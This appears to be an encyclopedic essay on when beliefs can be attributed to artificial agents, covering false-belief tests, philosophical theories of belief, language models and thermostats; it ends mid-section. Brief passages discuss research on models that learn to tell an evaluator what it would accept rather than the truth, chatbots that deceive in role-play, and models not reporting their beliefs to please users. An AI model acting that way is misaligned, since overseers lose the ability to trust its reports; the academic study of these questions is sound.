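# Attributing Beliefs to Artificial Agents

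## What beliefs are and the ways an agent can lack them

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information and acts on it, such as a household robot, a chess program or a chatbot that books train tickets. People often explain what these systems do by attributing beliefs to them. For example, someone might say that a chess program castled because it thought an attack was coming. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about when such an explanation is literally true, and about what an observer should say instead when it is not. An observer is any person, animal or machine that has to predict or explain the agent.

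Suppose a household robot's camera records a cup in the kitchen cupboard. While the robot is charging in another room, someone moves the cup to the dishwasher. The owner then asks for tea, and the robot goes to the cupboard and opens it, but the cup is gone. Most people would say that the robot believed the cup was in the cupboard.

### Belief, desire and knowledge

That explanation also needs a desire or goal. The robot went to the cupboard because it believed the cup was there and its goal was to fetch it. With another goal, the same belief would lead to other behaviour. A robot told to keep the cat away from breakable things would guard the cupboard, and one told to count the crockery would add the cup to its total without moving. In a human example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also prefer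 staying dry and believe that umbrellas keep water off.

A belief is a state that stands for the world being a certain way, can be wrong, and combines with many different goals to guide action. The word does not imply faith or doubt. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) count among people's beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Many devices respond to the world without having beliefs. A tap with a sensor runs while hands are under it and stops when they leave. Its behaviour tracks the hands, meaning that it varies reliably with them, but nothing in the tap stands for the hands in a form that could serve some other goal.

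Beliefs and desires also fail in different ways. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the term to divide belief-like attitudes from desire-like ones. A belief ought to match the world, so when the robot finds the shelf empty, its belief turns out to be false and needs revising. Its desire for the cup was not mistaken. The robot still wants the cup, so it looks somewhere else.

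A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and it is usually interpreted through betting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who thinks a restaurant is three times likelier to be open than closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. That person should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Credences make it harder to infer what an agent believes from its behaviour. A robot looking for an object may have a credence of 0.7 that it is in the cupboard and 0.3 that it is in the dishwasher, and still try the dishwasher first because searching it takes 10 seconds and searching the cupboard takes 60. Starting with the dishwasher takes 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 52 seconds on average, while starting with the cupboard takes 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 63. It is also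 doubtful that belief is just high credence. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is lower.

Knowledge requires more than belief. Nobody can know something false, so the robot with the missing cup believed that the cup was in the cupboard but did not know it. Even a true belief may not be knowledge. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues describe a man who believes that he has a house key in his pocket. The key he has in mind fell out of his jacket, but the other pocket holds a house key he has forgotten about. His belief is true by luck, and most people hesitate to say that he knows. An observer can also credit others with knowledge the observer lacks. For example, someone who has no idea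 where to buy an Italian newspaper can sensibly say, "Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper."

### The false-belief task

Psychologists use the term mindreading, or theory of mind, for representing another agent's mental states to predict what that agent will do. Their best-known test of it has the same plot as the story of the cup. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted the test from a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can name them. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne takes the marble and hides it in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

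The right answer is the basket. A child who ignores Sally's point of view and reports where the marble is will say the box, as most children under four do. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome answered correctly, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did.

The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could have answered correctly by saying where the marble was, without thinking about Sally at all. Philosophers made this point in 1978, in commentaries on a paper about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and Phillips and colleagues trace the field's long preoccupation with belief to those commentaries.

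A child who answers correctly may not have considered what Sally believes. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a hypothesis that the child instead follows a simple rule: people who saw what happened will get it right, and people who did not will get it wrong. With two hiding places, the only wrong one is the basket, so the rule gives the correct answer. If a third, empty container is added, the rule no longer determines which wrong place Sally will choose.

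Another worry is that the task would be hard even if it didn't involve minds. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the object in its first place, someone moves the object, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. The photograph goes out of date just as Sally's belief does, but it has no goals and doesn't look for anything, so having a false belief must involve more than being out of date.

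### Five situations in front of three boxes

Now the robot faces three closed boxes, A, B and C, and the cup is in one of them. An observer has to predict which box the robot will open first. The table lists five situations that are easy to confuse.

| Situation | What has happened | Forecast for the first box | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The robot saw the cup go into A; someone moved it to B behind the robot's back | A, almost certainly | Finds A empty and tries the others |
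| Ignorance of one question | The robot has learned that the cup is in one of the boxes, but not which | One third each | Skips boxes it has found empty; peeks or asks if it can |
| Unawareness of the question | Nothing has ever raised the question of where a cup might be | No search; one third each if it opens a box for some other reason | Does nothing to find out where the cup is |
| No beliefs at all | A mechanism that represents nothing makes the robot lift lids | Whatever the mechanism produces; one third each if the observer does not know the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism; it may open the same empty box again |
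| The observer's own uncertainty | The robot saw the cup go into a box; the observer did not see which | One third each | Takes the cup from the first box |

The figure one third appears in four of the five rows, and it means something different each time. It matches the ignorant robot's own credences, but for the robot that watched the cup go in, it measures only the observer's doubt, since that robot has none. Over 300 trials with the cup placed at random, the ignorant robot would open the right box first about 100 times and the informed robot 300 times, although the observer made the same forecast for both before every trial. The robots differ in whether their choices depend on where the cup is, and a forecast of the choice alone leaves that out.

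People may keep track of another agent's belief before they know what the belief is. Hegedüs and Király (2022), in *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information*, tested the idea that an observer first opens an empty "belief file" for another agent and fills it in later. They had 53 adults press a button to report whether a rotating box held an object. On some trials, a woman on the screen saw inside the box before the participant did, and participants answered faster on those trials. This result fits the idea of an empty file, but it fits equally well with participants merely noting that she had seen inside, which need not involve attributing a belief to her.

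An agent that doesn't know the answer to one question still has its other beliefs, and these can make it favor some options over others. A robot that doesn't know which box holds a cup will probably start with the leftmost one if it has always found cups there. Older children seem to reason about people in this way. In the first experiment of *Ignorance = doing what is reasonable*, five- and six-year-olds, but not four-year-olds, credited an agent with extra knowledge when its past experience could not explain its success.

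*The Pragmatics and the Normativity of Ignorance Attributions* uses "erotetic ignorance" to mean not knowing the answer to a question, such as which suspect committed a crime. A detective who is ignorant in this way knows about the crime and the suspects, so she can collect evidence. If she had never heard of the crime, she would be unaware and would do nothing about it. Unawareness is awkward to formalize because the modeler has the question in mind even though the agent does not.

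An agent may act, perhaps successfully, without having beliefs about anything. One example is a device that repeatedly lifts one of the three lids at random and keeps no record of which ones it has lifted. Its first choice looks exactly like the ignorant robot's. But the ignorant robot never reopens an empty box, so it needs two openings on average to find the cup, while the random device needs three. Adding a latch that jams each lid after one opening would bring the device's average down to two, but it would be odd to say that the latch had given it beliefs.

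A device that rolls toward the nearest metal would find a steel cup every time, just like the robot that saw where the cup went. An observer who treated the device as knowing where the cup was would predict its behavior correctly until someone swapped in a china cup or told the device to keep away from the cup. The robot with a belief can use the same information to avoid the cup or to fetch it. So an observer can't predict what a device will do just from knowing that it has no beliefs, and also needs to know something about its mechanism.

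### How things stand and how things work

The robot's belief about the cup concerned the state of things at that moment. The robot may also have beliefs about how its world works, such as that cups stay where people put them or that the owner clears the table at noon. A machine can be wrong about either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two football referees who rely on their linesmen to judge offside. The first referee's linesmen are right 99% of the time, and he repeats their mistake on an occasion when they are wrong. He understood his situation, and nobody in his place could have done better. The second referee's linesmen are always right, but he is convinced they have been bribed, so he discounts a correct report and rules out a good goal. He had all the information he needed but didn't use it because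 he was wrong about how his linesmen behave.

General information of this second sort makes up a world model, which is information in an agent that is enough to predict what its environment will do next, including in response to the agent's actions. A robot that has just been switched on in a dark room could have an excellent world model without knowing where anything is.

### How learned agents work

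A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it is given one, to actions. A programmer can write a policy by hand, but most of the systems that raise hard questions about belief learn theirs. A policy describes only inputs and outputs, so two machines with the same policy can work quite differently inside.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Some agents learn an explicit model that predicts what each action would lead to, and plan by comparing the predictions. Others have no such model and learn directly which actions tend to bring reward in which circumstances. These agents may still have built up information about the world in some other part of the system.

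A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and many language models now also act, by running programs or using websites. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts influence one another. Its internal activity consists of the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. Roughly, the weights store the general lessons of training, and the activity reflects the details of the current input. Researchers can record the activity while the network runs and alter it to see what changes.

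### Why the question matters in practice

Many ordinary claims about AI presuppose that it has beliefs. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. They define an honest answer as the one that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent has observed, so an agent with a mistaken model can be honest without being truthful. If a chatbot has no beliefs, its answers can be accurate or inaccurate, as a thermometer's readings can, but not honest or dishonest. Deception and intention also depend on belief. To deceive someone is, roughly, to lead them to believe what one does not believe oneself, and to intend a result is to act on some view of how to bring it about. Claims that a system has interests often depend on belief too, at least where the interest lies in getting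 what the system wants and the system must recognise whether it has got it.

Getting a system to report its beliefs is also an engineering problem. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and reward it for agreeing with an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. One system could learn to say what is correct, and another to say what the engineer would call correct. The two behave identically until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that training may produce the second kind of system when the evaluator would err in some situation outside the training set and the training process does not favor any one of several equally capable systems. They assume the system has beliefs, which they represent as a causal model, so their proof concerns how to elicit those beliefs. Whether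 language models have beliefs at all is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these systems meet key conditions for having internal representations on several philosophical theories, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

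## Philosophical theories of belief applied to artificial agents

Philosophers disagree about what a system needs to have beliefs, so a machine can have beliefs on one theory and lack them on another. On some theories, whether a system has beliefs depends only on what it does, while on others it also depends on how the system works internally or whether it has conscious experiences.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a party planner in a simulated town called Smallville, an example taken from work by Park and colleagues. The planner is a language agent, meaning a language model inside a larger program that lets it observe, remember and plan. The program records what the agent sees in a file called the memory stream. The language model picks out the memories that matter, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. This agent's backstory included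 the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of the town, asked what they would like to do at the party and changed its plans to suit them.

The other is an imaginary maze-playing agent trained by reinforcement learning. It sees only the squares next to it, and it scores a point when it reaches a coin. In every training maze, the coin was in the north-east corner. A single network turns the agent's recent observations into its next move, with no explicit planning, and the agent now gets the coin almost every time.

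### Interpretationism

For an interpretationist, the point of talking about beliefs and desires is to explain behaviour, and any system whose behaviour they explain well enough has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a recent definition along these lines by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's, which has roughly three requirements:

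1. An observer can predict the system by assuming that it acts rationally on certain beliefs and desires.
2. The assumption gives a great many useful predictions, in varied circumstances.
3. It works better than treating the system as a physical object or as a device with a known design.

Dennett calls this method of prediction the intentional stance. Someone who uses it attributes beliefs and desires together, without making any claim about the system's internal states. The system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to succeed.

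In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs don't exist only in the mind of the observer, because some patterns are there whether or not anyone notices them. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains that, by his test, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than a complete record of every element. It uses the example of the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A cell-by-cell record of a 200 by 200 grid over 400 steps takes 16 million bits. But if the grid holds only a glider, a small shape that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, an observer can say in one sentence that it will end up 100 cells further along. On Dennett's view, attributing a belief saves effort in the same way, and the belief is real because of that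 saving.

The party planner does well by this standard. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal of a party, little would connect the many conversations the agent had that day. The maze player does badly, because the rule "it heads north-east" is simpler than supposing that it wants the coin and believes the coin is in the north-east corner, and gives the same predictions. A player that remembered dead ends and went back for coins it had passed would be a better candidate, since no such short rule would cover its behaviour.

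Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, had a stricter standard for belief. An interpreter can't tell what a speaker's words mean without some idea of what the speaker believes, or the reverse, so Davidson thought the interpreter had to work out both at once. In essays of the 1970s and 1980s, he also argued that only creatures with language have beliefs. He thought that believing something requires grasping that one might be wrong. This takes the concept of belief, which one gets only by communicating with others. Neither the maze player nor a dog meets this requirement. Taken strictly, it may also exclude three-year-olds, most of whom can't yet say where Sally will look for her marble. The party planner can write sensibly about other people's mistakes, but a skeptic will ask whether it has the concept of belief or just uses the word.

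Under interpretationism, whether an agent has beliefs depends on whether attributing them helps predict its behavior, so belief ought to be easy to investigate. However, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* notes that researchers lack a systematic way to test whether attributing beliefs to a language model helps predict what it will do in new circumstances. Much of the case for the party planner relies on one striking story.

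### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, which covers both belief and desire. To believe that it is raining is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were raining and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

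Since belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, we can only test them against behaviour together. If someone moves the coin to the south-west corner and the maze player still goes north-east, it may want the coin and wrongly believe that the coin is in its usual place, or it may want to be in the north-east corner and have no beliefs about coins. Its behaviour on finding the corner empty might help us decide, since a player that wanted the coin would start searching. But training never rewarded any behaviour in that situation, so the player may just bump against the wall, which fits neither explanation.

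An observer can do better with the party planner by changing its goal from holding the party to avoiding it, leaving its memories alone, and checking whether it now uses those memories to stay away from the right house at the right time.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini interpret the dispositional theories more generously. They write that, on Stalnaker's theory, a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. The maze player arguably meets this condition just by turning at a wall. If that is enough for belief, few agents lack beliefs, but only because the theory's conditions are so easy to meet.

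In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel treats belief as a pattern of behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. People who believe this tend to say so if asked and to refuse to wear them (behavioural), to feel revolted at the sight of them (phenomenal, which concerns conscious experience), and to think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair (cognitive). He compares belief to a personality trait. An extravert is just someone who acts, feels and thinks as extraverts do, whatever kind of brain is responsible. Someone with only part of the pattern is an in-between case.

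If the party planner isn't conscious, then it is at best one of these in-between cases. Schwitzgebel's reason for including experience is that we attribute beliefs partly because we care what others feel and think privately. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not persuaded. If intelligent aliens arrived, they argue, we could know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. That seems right about how people would talk. Schwitzgebel doesn't insist on the point, and he offers a second word, "belief\*", for the pattern without the experience. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if:

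- it consistently gives that answer when someone asks;
- it often brings the fact in when it is relevant to something else;
- it rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it usually draws the relevant conclusions when the fact and its other beliefs\* imply them;
- all of this stays fairly stable unless evidence to the contrary turns up.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel tested whether language models answered questions consistently enough to count as having beliefs\*. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply it said iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said it preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He judged that the models of the time had no beliefs\* on such matters, though their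 answers about Paris were probably stable enough to count. Those models are now well out of date, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer one. A model may have beliefs\* about some propositions and not others, and Schwitzgebel doesn't expect a sharp line between its beliefs\* and its guesses.

Schwitzgebel thinks robots will settle the matter in practice. His example resembles the story of the missing cup, but with a nursing robot that can talk. The robot tells people that some pills are in the drawer where they used to be, and when it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether anybody moved them. People will want to say that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer, and Schwitzgebel expects them to drop the asterisk.

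### Representationalism

On the theories so far, what happens inside a system matters only through what the system does or feels. Representationalists hold that a believer must have internal states that stand for things and play the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote three conditions from Jerry Fodor, who set them out in 1987:

1. The states are semantically evaluable, which for a belief means that it can be true or false.
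2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. For example, people who want something and believe that an action will get it tend to take that action.

The party planner seems to meet all three, and we can tell this without looking inside a neural network. Its memories are English sentences, which are true or false, and the program uses them to decide what to do. Fodor thought that human thinking takes place in a language of thought, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for agents like this one the language is English. A doubter could reply that the memory stream is more like a diary. Someone who reads "dentist, 3 pm" in a diary comes to believe that they have an appointment, but the diary doesn't believe it. If the diary comparison is better, we still need to know whether the language model that reads the memory stream has states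 of its own that represent anything.

A theory of representation also has to allow for mistakes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Fred Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period. A state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and normal background conditions, the probability of its being so is 1. After learning, the state can occur when the thing it represents is absent, and it is then mistaken. According to teleosemantics, which appeals to function more generally, what a state represents depends on what evolution or some other selective process favoured it for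 doing.

Suppose some part of the maze player's network becomes active whenever the player heads for the corner. The coin was in the corner in every training maze, so training could have favoured this activity because of its connection with either the coin or the corner. After the coin moves, we can't say whether the network wrongly represents the coin as in the corner or correctly represents the corner. Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem involving toads, which snap at flies but would also snap at other small, dark, moving things.

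### Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein apply theories of this kind to the language model itself. They take five conditions for representation from different philosophers and argue that language models meet all of them. Their claim is about the activity inside the network, not the text it produces.

The simplest condition for belief is that an agent's internal states carry information about the world. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature from a network's activity. Probes can recover, for instance, whether a word is singular or plural, and a city's location.

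The states must also affect what the system does. A powerful enough probe might compute an answer that the network itself never uses, so researchers alter the network's activity and check whether the output changes. Given "I ate these", a language model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" as the next word. If changing the model's representation of "these" from plural to singular reverses that order, the model was using the representation. Goldstein and Levinstein cite successful interventions of this sort on grammar, on factual associations and on a network that plays the board game Othello.

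Fodor's requirement about everyday psychology is harder to test. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a study in which GPT-4 read stories about household objects and judged whether the objects were mops. In one story, Jane ties a bundle of cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later finds it and uses it on another spill. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to an object's structure and to how someone used it than to why someone had made it, which suggests that it had some grasp of how these causes fit together. But the researchers hesitated to conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models, and there is contrary evidence, since some models that have learned that A is B can't say that B is A. I think this is the weakest of the five cases, and it is the condition closest to what people ordinarily mean by belief.

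According to structural theories, a set of representations has to mirror relations in the world, as a map does. In one experiment, GPT-3 was given grids of zeros containing a single 1 and learned from examples to name the direction of the 1. After examples involving only north and east, it could also correctly name south and west, so it must already have represented the four directions in the right relation to one another. Experiments with colours gave similar results. But a matching structure doesn't determine what the representations are about, because several sets of things can have the same structure.

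The remaining condition is selection. Training keeps the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter. A bigger worry is that the initial training selects for predicting text, which needn't give a state the function of representing anything outside the text. One answer, which Millière and Buckner attribute to Mollo and Millière, is that when developers go on to train a model on people's preferences, they reward accuracy about the world, and this can give the model's states the function of representing it.

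Together the five conditions make a good case that language models represent things, but they may be easy to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some degree, but argue that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

### Why dispositions to act remain open

Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether language models act in stable ways, since a library is full of representations but does nothing with them. They don't see text-only output as a serious obstacle, because some models control robot arms and a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. They also cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. An earlier ChatGPT model offered more as proposer if it had already played the other role. Agents that write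 software provide stronger evidence, because they break a task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because of three features of such agents. Users set their goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and their behaviour may come from a mix of training influences rather than a unified set of aims. The worry about goals seems to me to count more against desires than against beliefs. When an agent pursues whatever goal the user types in, an observer can easily check whether it uses the same information for many goals. Whether an agent keeps memories between sessions depends partly on its design, as the party planner's memory stream shows.

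They consider instability the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, so the one playing chess today is not the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

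These replies lead to different expectations. If the model has stable beliefs and misreports them, researchers should find the same internal state behind conflicting answers. If each conversation has its own agent, the internal state should change along with the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein don't choose between the replies, and they call for more research on how stable a model's strategies are when the prompt changes. They expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect a network completely.

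### Starting from what chatbots do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we should begin with ordinary observations instead of theories. One such observation is that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. On their view, answering a question makes sense as an action only if whoever answers has beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts the observation should accept that ChatGPT has both. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their conclusion that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans."

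Much of their case is criticism of skeptics. They reject the argument that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but nobody concludes that it is just linen and cotton and has no value. They also object to inferring from a chatbot's bad performance that it has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers too, and no one concludes that they have no beliefs.

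These criticisms are fair, but they don't establish the starting observation. A skeptic can agree that the chatbot produced the right words but deny that it answered in the sense that implies beliefs, since even a ticket machine answers questions in some sense. Cappelen and Dever's argument therefore moves the dispute from the word "believe" to the word "answer". It will persuade people who find it natural to say that chatbots literally answer questions, and there may be many of them.

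### Objections about training

Many skeptics doubt that a system could have beliefs about a world it knows only through text. In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, a brilliant octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus won't understand the description, because it has never seen anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure about the octopus. It carries information about the catapult if it can predict what the islanders will say next, but it is unclear whether it meets their other conditions.

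They do reject the general claim that indirect contact with the world is too little for representation. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the network, so a causal chain connects cats to the network. Representation may not even need such a chain. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in pressure produces both. A capable system might also form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the text it reads. And many models now take in images, so at best the objection applies to some systems.

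A second complaint is that developers train language models only to predict the next word. Anyone who concludes from this that the models only predict words commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This conclusion confuses the objective a system was trained on with what the system does as a result, and it ignores the later stages of training. Goldstein and Levinstein add that someone who had to predict the next word of a physics textbook would benefit from learning some physics. This shows that training on prediction could produce beliefs, but not that it has done so in any given model.

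Another objection is that the models may have memorised a vast number of answers and apply shallow rules to the rest. Goldstein and Levinstein reply with a study of a network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic. At first it solved every sum it had practised but did poorly on new ones. After thousands more rounds of training, it had found a general method that also solved the new sums, and had discarded the memorised answers. But the study covers only one small network and one kind of sum, and Millière and Buckner report that large models can still fail on slight variations of familiar puzzles. Even if models do rely on memory, a memorised answer can still be a belief. Most people have memorised that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, and they believe it because they can use it to address a letter, plan a trip or win a quiz.

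Grace Helton holds that a believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong evidence. A language model may not meet this requirement, because its weights are usually fixed once training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still respond to evidence within a conversation. They suggest that its temporary states of activity could be beliefs even if the fixed contents of its weights are not.

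### Role-play

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "believes" encourage people to see large language models as more human than they are. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, kept the everyday vocabulary by treating a chatbot as playing a part. If it appears to deceive someone, for example, we can describe the deceit as part of the role.

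This gives the skeptic a strong objection. An actor who says on stage that the cup is poisoned doesn't believe it, but does have other beliefs, such as that the theatre is full. A language model may have no beliefs apart from the roles it plays. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes how easily a change of context alters what a model seems to believe, and how readily models treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play along.

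Keeling and Street reply that the characters themselves may have beliefs. They compare a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Thinking about what the queen wants is a good way to predict what will happen in the game, but they deny that she has a mind, because the players' minds explain everything she does more simply and reliably. If the fire alarm goes off, Roberta will leave the table whatever the queen thinks. With a chatbot, they argue, there is no such better explanation. They reject both the idea that the user is pretending alone and the idea that the model is a second player with a mind of its own. If something like Dennett's theory is true, that leaves the character as the real pattern.

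Jonathan Birch objects that no single thing persists through the conversation that could be the character, since a data centre in Vancouver may compute one reply and a data centre in Virginia may compute the next. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the exchange between user and model and persists through the text of the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly ties the interlocutor to a conversation's thread of memory.

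I find the comparison with the queen helpful, but it could also apply to the character. If facts about the underlying model, such as a general tendency to please users, turned out to predict conversations better than facts about the character, the character would be in the queen's position. An observer who attributes a belief in one conversation may therefore learn little from it about the next.

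### Useful fictions

Fictionalists think that we only pretend that chatbots have beliefs, because the pretence is convenient. Mallory (2023) takes a view of this kind in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that when an assumption explains a great deal, we normally take that as evidence that it is true. Physicists, for example, believe in gravity because it explains how things move. Unlike Dennett, List thinks that successful explanation is a sign of beliefs but isn't what having beliefs consists in, just as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive. He adds that a description of a system's algorithm is compatible with a description of its goals, just as facts about neurons don't show that voters have no preferences.

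List's argument seems weaker for language models than for most agents. Developers train these models on text by people who have beliefs, so much of the models' output would probably fit a description in terms of beliefs whether or not the models had any. The argument is stronger when a system's actions support an explanation in terms of beliefs, as with an agent that repairs software.

Chalmers avoids the issue by speaking of quasi-beliefs, which a system has if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define belief itself in exactly this way. They offer the definition as a claim about what belief is, whereas Chalmers uses it to introduce a new term.

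### Where the disagreement is about a word

One test of whether a dispute is verbal is whether the two sides expect different things to happen. Chalmers and an interpretationist could agree on everything a chatbot will do, yet Chalmers would say "quasi-belief" where the interpretationist would say "belief". Dennett and Schwitzgebel would both expect the nursing robot to go to the drawer, though they might disagree about whether it believes the pills are there. The real uncertainty is whether the robot is conscious, and we can't settle that by defining belief.

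The dispute between interpretationists and representationalists is substantive. A system that works by thousands of separate shortcuts may behave like a believer for a long time and then fail in a situation that none of them covers. Inspecting its internal workings may reveal this risk even when its past behaviour does not, so even an interpretationist has a reason to care about them.

Comparing theories can also expose bad arguments, such as the inference that a model only predicts words because it was trained to predict them, and it can help experimenters decide what to look for. It can't show that a particular model's states are stable enough to guide its actions. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that language models may be so unlike other minds that there is no fact of the matter about how existing concepts apply to them.

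How many artificial agents have beliefs depends heavily on the theory. On the generous reading of Stalnaker, almost any machine that pursues a goal flexibly has beliefs. By Davidson's standard, no machine without language does, and if belief requires consciousness, perhaps no machine does. The strict theories don't make prediction any harder, though. Someone who denies that the party planner has beliefs can still say that it believes\* the party is on Valentine's Day and expect it to turn up then. The maze player is harder to predict, because neither "believes" nor "believes\*" helps much once the coin has moved. An observer would need to know how the player was working all along, or at least where the coin was in training.

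## Thought experiments and animal tests that separate belief from tracking

A maze player that heads north-east after the coin has moved may have a false belief or no belief at all. To work out what would settle such cases, philosophers have looked at simpler systems that act successfully but seem to lack something believers have. The best-known examples are a thermostat, a bacterium, a wasp and an imaginary machine that looks up its answers in a table.

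### The thermostat

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that even a thermostat has beliefs. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy credited it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, such as beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

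He admitted that this was partly a provocation, and that anyone can understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it. But the three beliefs meet his criteria for attributing beliefs to any machine. They are consistent, come from observation, and lead to actions that serve the goal. He also wanted attributions to be economical, so he attributed no beliefs to a stone, which does nothing that needs explaining.

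The thermostat's "too cold" state does nothing except turn on the heat. In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett pointed out that the same device, attached to a different sensor and switch, could control the water level in a tank, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature in particular. He then imagined improving it by adding, for instance, an eye that could spot shivering people and an ear for complaints about the cold. The more such connections the device has, the fewer other jobs it could do unchanged and the more definitely its states concern the warmth of a room, so for Dennett a thermostat differs from a person only in degree.

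### The bacterium

Some bacteria contain chains of magnetic particles that turn them like compass needles. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) explains that in the Northern Hemisphere these bacteria usually respond to high oxygen by swimming towards magnetic north. This also takes them down to water with the oxygen level they prefer.

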